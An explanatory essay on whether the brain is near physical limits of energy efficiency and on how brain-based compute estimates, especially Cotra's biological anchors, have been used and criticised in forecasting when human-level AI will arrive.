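In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limits on energy efficiency. He wrote that Landauer's minimum applies only to a switch that is wrong half the time, and that a reliable switch needs about 50 times as much energy. He treated a wire as a chain of pieces about a nanometre long, each using this larger amount to pass on a bit, and estimated that the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt to carry signals reliably. He estimated that synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt if they do the equivalent of 8-bit multiplication with noisy electrical charges. He put the brain's actual use at about 10 watts, which would leave it little room to save energy.

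Cannell thought the brain's efficiency mattered for how AI will develop. If brains were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching the brain, or reach the limit much sooner if AI sped up the work. If brains are near the limit, chips will match them only after most of the possible improvement has been made, and a sudden leap far beyond human ability is less likely. He also expected AI to become brain-like, because brains would be "what economically efficient intelligence looks like in practice".

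His argument also suggests that neurons are slow because this lets the brain have a vast memory while using little power. Energy use rises with speed, and he calculated that a device as efficient as the brain would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a commenter called DaemonicSigil agreed that a reliable bit needs a higher energy barrier, but argued that a machine can recover most of this energy when it erases the bit. A machine can also multiply digitally instead of using noisy charges. A digital 8-bit multiplication has a theoretical minimum of less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's account. Physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

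Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which don't recover the energy of their signals, and conceded that he should say so more consistently. His claim is therefore about an engineering limit, which can be real but can change with new devices.

Steven Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, disputed the claim even for ordinary wires. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts can carry information through a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Because the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, the wires lose roughly a million times more energy than necessary. Byrnes listed several kinds of switches and voltage converters that would let the wires run at lower voltages, but he wasn't optimistic that any would soon reach commercial chips.

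The organiser of a prize for checking Cannell's argument gave awards to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and two others. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* includes a counterexample from the debate, a 100-metre coaxial cable with a calculated loss of about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's theoretical minimum of about 10. Such a cable is too thick to replace the microscopic wires on a chip, but it still refutes Cannell's figure as a physical minimum. The organiser had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but became much more sceptical and now thinks Cannell's model of wires is probably invalid.

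Cannell may still be right that chips made with today's methods have limited room to improve. This limit would slow progress beyond the brain's efficiency, but it would not stop a less efficient machine from matching the brain's abilities.

### Neuromorphic chips

Some neuromorphic chips already use much less energy than GPUs on particular tasks, but their results are hard to compare because companies choose different tasks and test against different GPUs.

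Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It can simulate 1.15 billion simple neurons with 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt on conventional neural networks, without batching. This is over three times the B200's peak, but that figure relies on networks in which many connections are missing and many units are silent. Hala Point is also far less efficient than the brain. Holding 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 such machines, which could draw 2 megawatts, twice as much as the B200 servers needed to store the weights.

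SpiNNaker 2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip has about 150 small processor cores, and the large machine in Dresden has about 5 million. Researchers have run a small language model on a SpiNNaker 2 chip. The model's units send a signal only when their state has changed enough. The model matched an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers have largely replaced, and the chip used less energy than conventional hardware when handling one request at a time.

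IBM's NorthPole doesn't use spikes, but it keeps all its weights in memory spread among its 256 cores. In 2023 IBM reported that, running the network ResNet-50, NorthPole classified about 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar manufacturing technology. In 2024 the company ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. The system produced each token in less than a millisecond and was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest GPU in the comparison. But GPUs are less efficient when set up for speed, and when IBM compared NorthPole with the most efficient GPU, it emphasised NorthPole's speed instead. At the same ratio of cards to weights, a model with a trillion weights would also need more than 5,000 cards.

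A 2025 experiment on Loihi 2 ran a language model with 370 million weights, redesigned to avoid most multiplications. Early results suggested up to three times the speed and half the energy of a transformer on a small GPU for portable devices. That gain would be useful in a phone or a robot, but it is much smaller than the ratios people quote between brains and computers.

None of these experiments trained or ran a frontier model, so they don't show that neuromorphic chips can replace accelerators for the most capable AI. Neuromorphic chips have the greatest advantage when they serve one user, process little data at a time and have many inactive units. A data centre can get much of the same saving by batching requests.

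### Boahen's case for dendrites

Boahen, who has designed brain-inspired chips since the 1980s, thinks engineers should copy more of the brain than its spikes. Stanford HAI's *Brains Could Help Solve a Fundamental Problem in Computer Engineering* (2022) describes his proposal, which he published in *Nature*. Long wires waste energy, and stacking transistors in layers shortens them, but heat doesn't escape easily from a stacked chip. He proposes solving this by sending fewer signals and making each one carry more information.

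Experiments show that a dendrite responds more strongly to inputs that arrive in order from its tip towards the cell body than to the same inputs in reverse. Boahen designed a model of a stretch of dendrite that responds only to one exact sequence. If ten neurons stand for the digits 0 to 9, three spikes in order can represent any number from 0 to 999, a range that requires ten bits in binary. A dendrite tuned to 4, 7, 1 responds only to 471.

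Boahen believes that chips built this way could eventually run GPT-3 on a phone. His proposal targets communication, which uses the most energy in both brains and chips, but it requires a new kind of device and networks that can use it. He compares the likely timescale to that of quantum computing, which has taken decades.

### Does inefficiency limit AI?

In an online discussion, Byrnes objected to the idea that AI must first match the brain's efficiency. He wrote that even if a computer running a brain-like program used 10,000 times a brain's power, its electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage. That machine would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and $20 at 10 cents. His comparison with the minimum wage therefore holds only if electricity is cheap, but many skilled workers earn well over $20 an hour.

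The chips would cost more than the power. About 110 B200s in their servers draw 200 kilowatts, and renting them would cost over $300 an hour, assuming $3 per chip per hour. A company could still make money if the system did the work of several experts or worked much faster than one. The cost of electricity alone would rule out a human-level system only at the highest estimates of the brain's computing power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the chips' peak speed, electricity for 1e15 FLOP/s costs about 2 cents an hour, for 1e17 about $2, and for 1e21 about $22,000.

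Energy matters more for how many such systems could run than for whether one can exist. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculates that 5 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity supply, would run only 250 million human-level systems at 20 kilowatts each. At Byrnes's 200 kilowatts, it would run 25 million. The commenter adds that GPU production would become the limit long before electricity did.

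Efficiency also matters a lot for machines that carry their own energy. A one-kilowatt-hour battery could power a 20-watt brain for 50 hours but a B200 for only one. A robot can send harder problems to a data centre, but it needs local computing for tasks that can't wait for a reply, such as keeping its balance.

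## Do brain-based figures predict the compute needed to build human-level AI?

Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s covers the compute needed to run an AI system but not to train it. Forecasters have used the brain's speed to predict when human-level AI will arrive in two ways. In the older method, they ignore training and estimate when a computer as fast as a brain will become affordable. In the newer one, which Ajeya Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy in 2020, they first use the brain's speed to estimate how much compute training would take.

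### Dating AI by the price of hardware

Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up an estimate for the retina, made forecasts of the older kind for about thirty years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains how they changed.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1e12 | A million linked microprocessors, paid for by a project on the scale of Apollo | Ten years later |
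| Late 1970s | 1e12 | A supercomputer, with the level of effort that weapons laboratories receive | Twenty years later |
| Mid-1980s | 1e13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 1e14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold, but that explains only part of the delay. No Apollo-scale AI project appeared, so he kept moving the date back to when a cheaper class of machine would be fast enough. His 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by five years. Going from one end of Carlsmith's main range to the other moves it by twenty, as does going from a $10 million supercomputer to a $1,000 computer. The forecast therefore depended as much on who would pay for the machine as on neuroscience.

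In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) assumed that nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI companies later found a reason to do so, because they can sell the use of one trained model to millions of customers. Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training and copy the results into every robot. But he based his predicted date on the robot's computer alone.

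He also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3e12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth efficient at chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

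Ray Kurzweil used the same method in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, with a figure of 1e16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020 and allowed roughly another decade for the software, which gave his date of 2029 for human-level AI.

Moravec's hardware forecast turned out better than Kurzweil's. By 2022, a graphics card that cost a few thousand dollars could do more than 1e14 low-precision operations a second, although Moravec had been counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer. Kurzweil had forecast 1e16 operations a second for $1,000, but a B200 costs far more than that and is still slower, even with 4-bit numbers. Robots with human abilities did not arrive at the same time as the graphics card. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots with computers of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050,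 about twenty years after his date for cheap hardware. Neither he nor Kurzweil had a way to calculate this delay.

### From running compute to training compute

Cotra tried to fill this gap by estimating when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander outlines her method in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten. She estimated the brain's running compute and the computation needed to train a neural network with the same running compute, then allowed for future improvements in training methods.

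The conversion uses the idea of a subjective second, the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives Cotra's example of reading, which people do at three or four words a second. A model with a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second does about as many FLOPs per subjective second as a person. This measure removes the effect of speed, so that

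training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds of training

The number of subjective seconds is much harder to estimate than the first factor. If a machine learned as efficiently as a person, it would need one childhood and youth. Cotra counted 32 years, or about 1e9 seconds:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

This is the basis of her "lifetime anchor", one of six analogies between training an AI model and the development of the brain. She called them biological anchors.

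### Cotra's six anchors

Epoch AI lists the median training compute for each anchor and the weight Cotra gave it. All the medians assume 2020 training methods.

| Anchor | Training it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e32 | 15% |
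| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing in nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

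Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple product. She raised it mainly because machines that people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because models on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, weren't transformative. If 1e24 FLOP were enough, there was a good chance they would have been.

The three neural-network anchors start from a network that does about as many FLOPs per subjective second as the brain. Cotra gave it the number of parameters typical of such networks, and used experiments on smaller networks to estimate how many data points it would need. In her formula, the data needed grows with the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

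A data point can be much longer than a second. The "effective horizon length" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. A model that learns to run a company might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. The training compute is then

FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

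Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. Even the short-horizon anchor implies about 3 billion years of experience, since 1e32 FLOP at 1e15 FLOP per subjective second is 1e17 seconds.

The genome anchor treats the genome as what evolution trained. As Moravec noted in 1998, the genome contains only a few billion bits, or less than a billion bytes, so the model has few parameters and needs fewer data points. But a genome's fitness depends on how well an animal survives and reproduces, so each data point takes years. Unlike the evolution anchor, this one assumes that engineers can search much more efficiently than natural selection, by calculating which changes would improve the model.

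For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 1e21 animals with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. If a nematode performs about 1e4 FLOP/s, the total is 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds (roughly 300 million years). *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviewed criticisms of this anchor and proposed an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

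### From FLOP to dates

Cotra turned these amounts into dates by forecasting how much computation the largest training run could use. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on a single run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

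Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Cotra (2020) announced the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now thought AI could become transformative by automating AI research, without first being able to do most other work. She also found shorter training horizons more plausible, since a programming model can learn from quick feedback. And on some tests, AI had progressed faster than forecasters expected. None of these reasons came from new evidence about the brain.

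Cotra's largest mistake seems to have been underestimating how quickly training methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses John Crox's review of a later version of the model. Cotra had expected "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to data from Epoch AI, it grew 10.7-fold a year. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected better methods to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, and they actually tripled it each year.

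The assumed growth rate makes a large difference over many years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3e23 FLOP, and 1e34 is near the middle of Cotra's anchors. Going from one to the other would take about 19 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about ten years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the later version, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra admitted that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main evidence was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

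The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the whole model amounted to the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that a few poorly researched numbers determined the result. Astral Codex Ten rejects the first criticism but accepts the second. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued that the model was too confident because Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges.

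Astral Codex Ten points out that the corrected date of 2030 agrees with current opinion, but that opinion may be wrong, so the agreement does not confirm the prediction. The correction shows only that Cotra's anchors are compatible with much earlier dates than she gave.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued against using biology to estimate how much compute human-level AI will need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power differently. He thought they use computation differently too, so the number of operations in a brain, a lifetime or the history of evolution is no guide to how many a machine will need.

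Yudkowsky's second argument was that AI research advances by adopting new methods as well as by making existing ones more efficient. It had moved from hand-written logical rules to huge searches such as Deep Blue's, and later to neural networks that learn from data. Another such change could make Cotra's figures for 2020 methods irrelevant. *Bio Anchors*, a copy of Alexander's 2022 essay, explains that Yudkowsky thought this made Cotra's dates too late as well as too uncertain. If the known methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

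By 2026 AI had advanced faster than Cotra predicted, as Yudkowsky expected, but mostly not for the reason he gave. According to Astral Codex Ten, no change of method since 2020 would make her framework useless. Models that reason at length before they answer, which appeared in 2024, may have sped up progress on longer tasks, but they use the same kind of network. However, Yudkowsky had expected early success from either existing methods or new ones.

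The usual reply to his first argument is that the anchors don't have to describe how a machine will work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, made this reply in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting limits. If a very wasteful method of producing intelligence would work, AI should arrive by the time someone can afford that method, and a better one would only bring AI sooner.

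This works less well for the evolution anchor, even though it is so high a limit. The anchor counts only the computation inside animals, but repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating their environment, which could take far more computation. Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. People can only exist on a planet where it did, so its success here doesn't show that a second attempt of the same size would probably succeed.

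A 2022 finding gives Yudkowsky's first argument some support. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers had been training networks that were too large on too little data. Smaller networks trained on more data performed better for the same amount of computation. Good models therefore needed less computation, but in Cotra's framework the finding pointed to AI arriving later, because she had based the network's size on the brain and a network of that size needed more data than she had assumed. Readers of her update objected that a more efficient way to train models can't be a reason to expect AI later. Forecasters can avoid this problem by assuming that a smaller network would be enough, but then they are no longer basing its size on the brain.

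### Byrnes's case for the lifetime anchor

Steven Byrnes defended the anchor to which Cotra gave the least weight. He argued that training a model corresponds to what one person learns in a lifetime, the genome to the code a programmer writes before training, and evolution to researchers' search for good code. If he is right, estimates of training compute shouldn't include evolution's computation, because engineers do that part by thinking and experimenting. Training should then take roughly the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by a billion seconds.

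The genome's few billion bits can't specify the strengths of 1e14 synapses, so most of the information in an adult's synapses must come from elsewhere, mainly learning. But the genome, though small, may contain learning rules and instincts that took a very long time to evolve, and engineers who don't have them may need far more data to get the same result.

Language models need far more data than people do. A person who read four words a second for 16 hours a day would read about 2.7 billion words in 32 years, while large language models train on trillions. Developers make up for the models' inefficient learning with extra data, so a training run can use more computation than a human lifetime even if the model uses much less computation per word than a brain does.

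The lifetime anchor also counts only one learner, which makes sense for skills that nearly everyone acquires, such as speaking, but less sense for rare ones. Thousands of children study the board game Go full-time for every one who becomes a world champion, and nobody can tell at the start which child it will be. If a single training run reliably produces a champion, the fair comparison is with all the children's learning, and one lifetime is too low an estimate of the compute human society uses.

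Byrnes's argument is best read as a claim that, if researchers find a learning method about as good as the brain's, about 1e24 FLOP should be enough to train a system with it. It doesn't predict when they will find one.

### What large training runs have shown

Developers passed 1e24 FLOP several years ago. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates, because the companies haven't published their own.

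| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Multiple of 1e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3e23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5e24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2e25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5e26 | 500 |

None of these models could do everything an educated adult can. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. METR, an organisation that tests them, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest its tests can measure. But AI companies still need programmers to direct and correct their models, and a model in use doesn't normally learn a job by doing it for months, as a new employee does.

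Human-level AI therefore does not arrive as soon as a training run uses as much computation as a human lifetime. With the methods developers used, 1e24 FLOP was not enough, and neither was 20 times as much. Judging by Grok 4, even 500 times as much seems not to have been enough, although a model's abilities depend on more than computation.

The record doesn't refute Byrnes's claim, because none of these models learns in the way he describes. It is also weak evidence about Carlsmith's estimate of running compute, since poor training can keep a model from matching a person even if its hardware is fast enough. The raw lifetime figure is uncertain too. If the brain needs 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, a lifetime comes to 1e26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training used only five times that.

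Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 1e28 FLOP is harder to test because it assumes the methods of 2020, and later methods get more out of each operation. Grok 4's training used a twentieth of that figure. If efficiency tripled every year, five years of progress multiplied it by about 240, and the training was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 12 times the anchor, though still about 800 times below the short-horizon median. If efficiency grew by only 30% a year, as Cotra assumed, the training was equivalent to about 2e27 FLOP, which is below even the lifetime anchor. Whether Grok 4 passed the anchor therefore depends on an estimate of software progress that has nothing to do with the brain.

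The evidence about horizon lengths is better. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, which rules out the shortest horizons, and that training for human-level AI probably won't need horizons of years. But this confuses the length of task a model can complete, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long training has to wait for useful feedback. Language models get most of their basic training by predicting one token at a time, with almost immediate feedback, yet some can now complete tasks that take a person many hours. This suggests that long tasks don't always require long training horizons, which favours Cotra's lower anchors. However, developers also train these models on longer tasks with feedback at the end, so short-horizon training may not fully explain this ability.

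### Running on less than a brain's FLOP/s

Models in use perform far fewer operations a second than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral AI, uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. Each of them takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, the model needs

49e9 parameters × 2 FLOPs × 50 tokens per second ≈ 5e12 FLOP/s

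This is 1/200 of 1e15 FLOP/s, although the model writes several times faster than a person can speak. That gap alone doesn't show that Carlsmith's estimate is 200 times too high, or that the model does a person's work with 0.5% of a brain's compute.

Neither conclusion follows, partly because the speed of 50 tokens a second is arbitrary. On enough hardware, the same model could in principle serve 200 users at once and produce 10,000 tokens a second. It would then use about 1e15 FLOP/s, the same as the estimate for the brain, without being able to solve any problem it couldn't solve before. Cotra's subjective seconds avoid this mistake. A person reads about 3.5 words, or roughly five tokens, a second. At that pace, Mistral Large 4 uses about 5e11 FLOP per subjective second, roughly 1/2,000 of the estimate for the brain.

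The remaining gap is also hard to interpret. While a person reads, the brain also processes sights and sounds, keeps the body upright, and changes its synapses so that the person remembers the text the next day. Mistral Large 4 does none of this while it writes. If a tenth of the brain's computing goes to language, the fair comparison is with 1e14 FLOP/s, but nobody has measured that share. Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of what would be enough for all the brain's tasks, so a program that does some of them with less doesn't contradict it.

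In 1998, Moravec pointed out an even larger mismatch. He estimated that a computer would need to run 1e14 instructions a second to imitate a person. He also calculated that a person imitating a computer, by working through its instructions one at a time, would manage less than one a second, so which of the two looks more powerful depends on the task.

Comparisons with animals show why FLOP/s is a poor guide to particular abilities. Cotra estimates that GPT-3, which can write an essay, does about as many operations per subjective second as the brain of a bee, which can find its way home from a flower. In her 2022 update, she cited the difficulty of predicting abilities this way as a reason she had been unsure what her framework implied about the next few years. She compared the problem to asking how well a mouse could write code if people had bred mice for programming over thousands of years.

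### What forecasters use now

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do rather than from the brain. The best-known trend is METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that this length, at 80% reliability, doubles every 170 days. On that trend, AI would reach tasks that take a person a month in four years, and might then start to speed up AI research substantially. Four years is about 8.6 doublings, which implies a starting length of roughly 26 minutes. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, which would shorten the four years to three.

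The weak point of forecasts based on task length is the choice of target. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would need to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously accelerate its own development. Another group could choose a year. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.2 months, it would reach year-long tasks about 15 months after month-long ones. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will stay the same or keep getting shorter.

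Partly for this reason, the AI Futures team now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the team extrapolates the uplift minus 1. One member's median estimates, from mid-2026, were an uplift of 2 that would have to reach 20 before AI could replace human programmers, with the difference doubling every five months:

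- growth needed: (20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19 times
- doublings needed: log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2
- time: 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date in the first half of 2028. The target is easier to justify than a task length, but the starting point is hard to measure. In a survey, Anthropic employees estimated their uplift at about 4. An experiment by METR found only 1.04 to 1.2, but this is probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would make the date about a year later.

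In its third method, the team fits a curve relating a leading AI company's revenue to the abilities of its models, then guesses how much the company would earn if its models could replace programmers. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, competition, and how many chips the company uses to serve customers.

The AI Futures team infers compute requirements from the progress of existing systems instead of from a brain, but it keeps Cotra's structure of estimating how much effective compute a milestone requires and how fast developers will get it. One reviewer of Cotra's draft said this structure was its main value and compared it to a climate model into which people can put their own numbers.

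Brain figures are still useful where there is no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters can't measure progress towards a completely new kind of system, such as one that learns the way Byrnes expects, and the brain is the only working example they can use to estimate how much computation it might need. Brain figures can also help estimate how many AI systems a given supply of chips could run. Shiller explains that some researchers measure the scale of future digital minds by the total number of basic operations they perform, which avoids having to decide whether a thousand copies of one model are one mind or a thousand. But the total means little to most people until it is converted into a number of human brains, and that number differs by a factor of 10,000 depending on which end of Carlsmith's main range is used.
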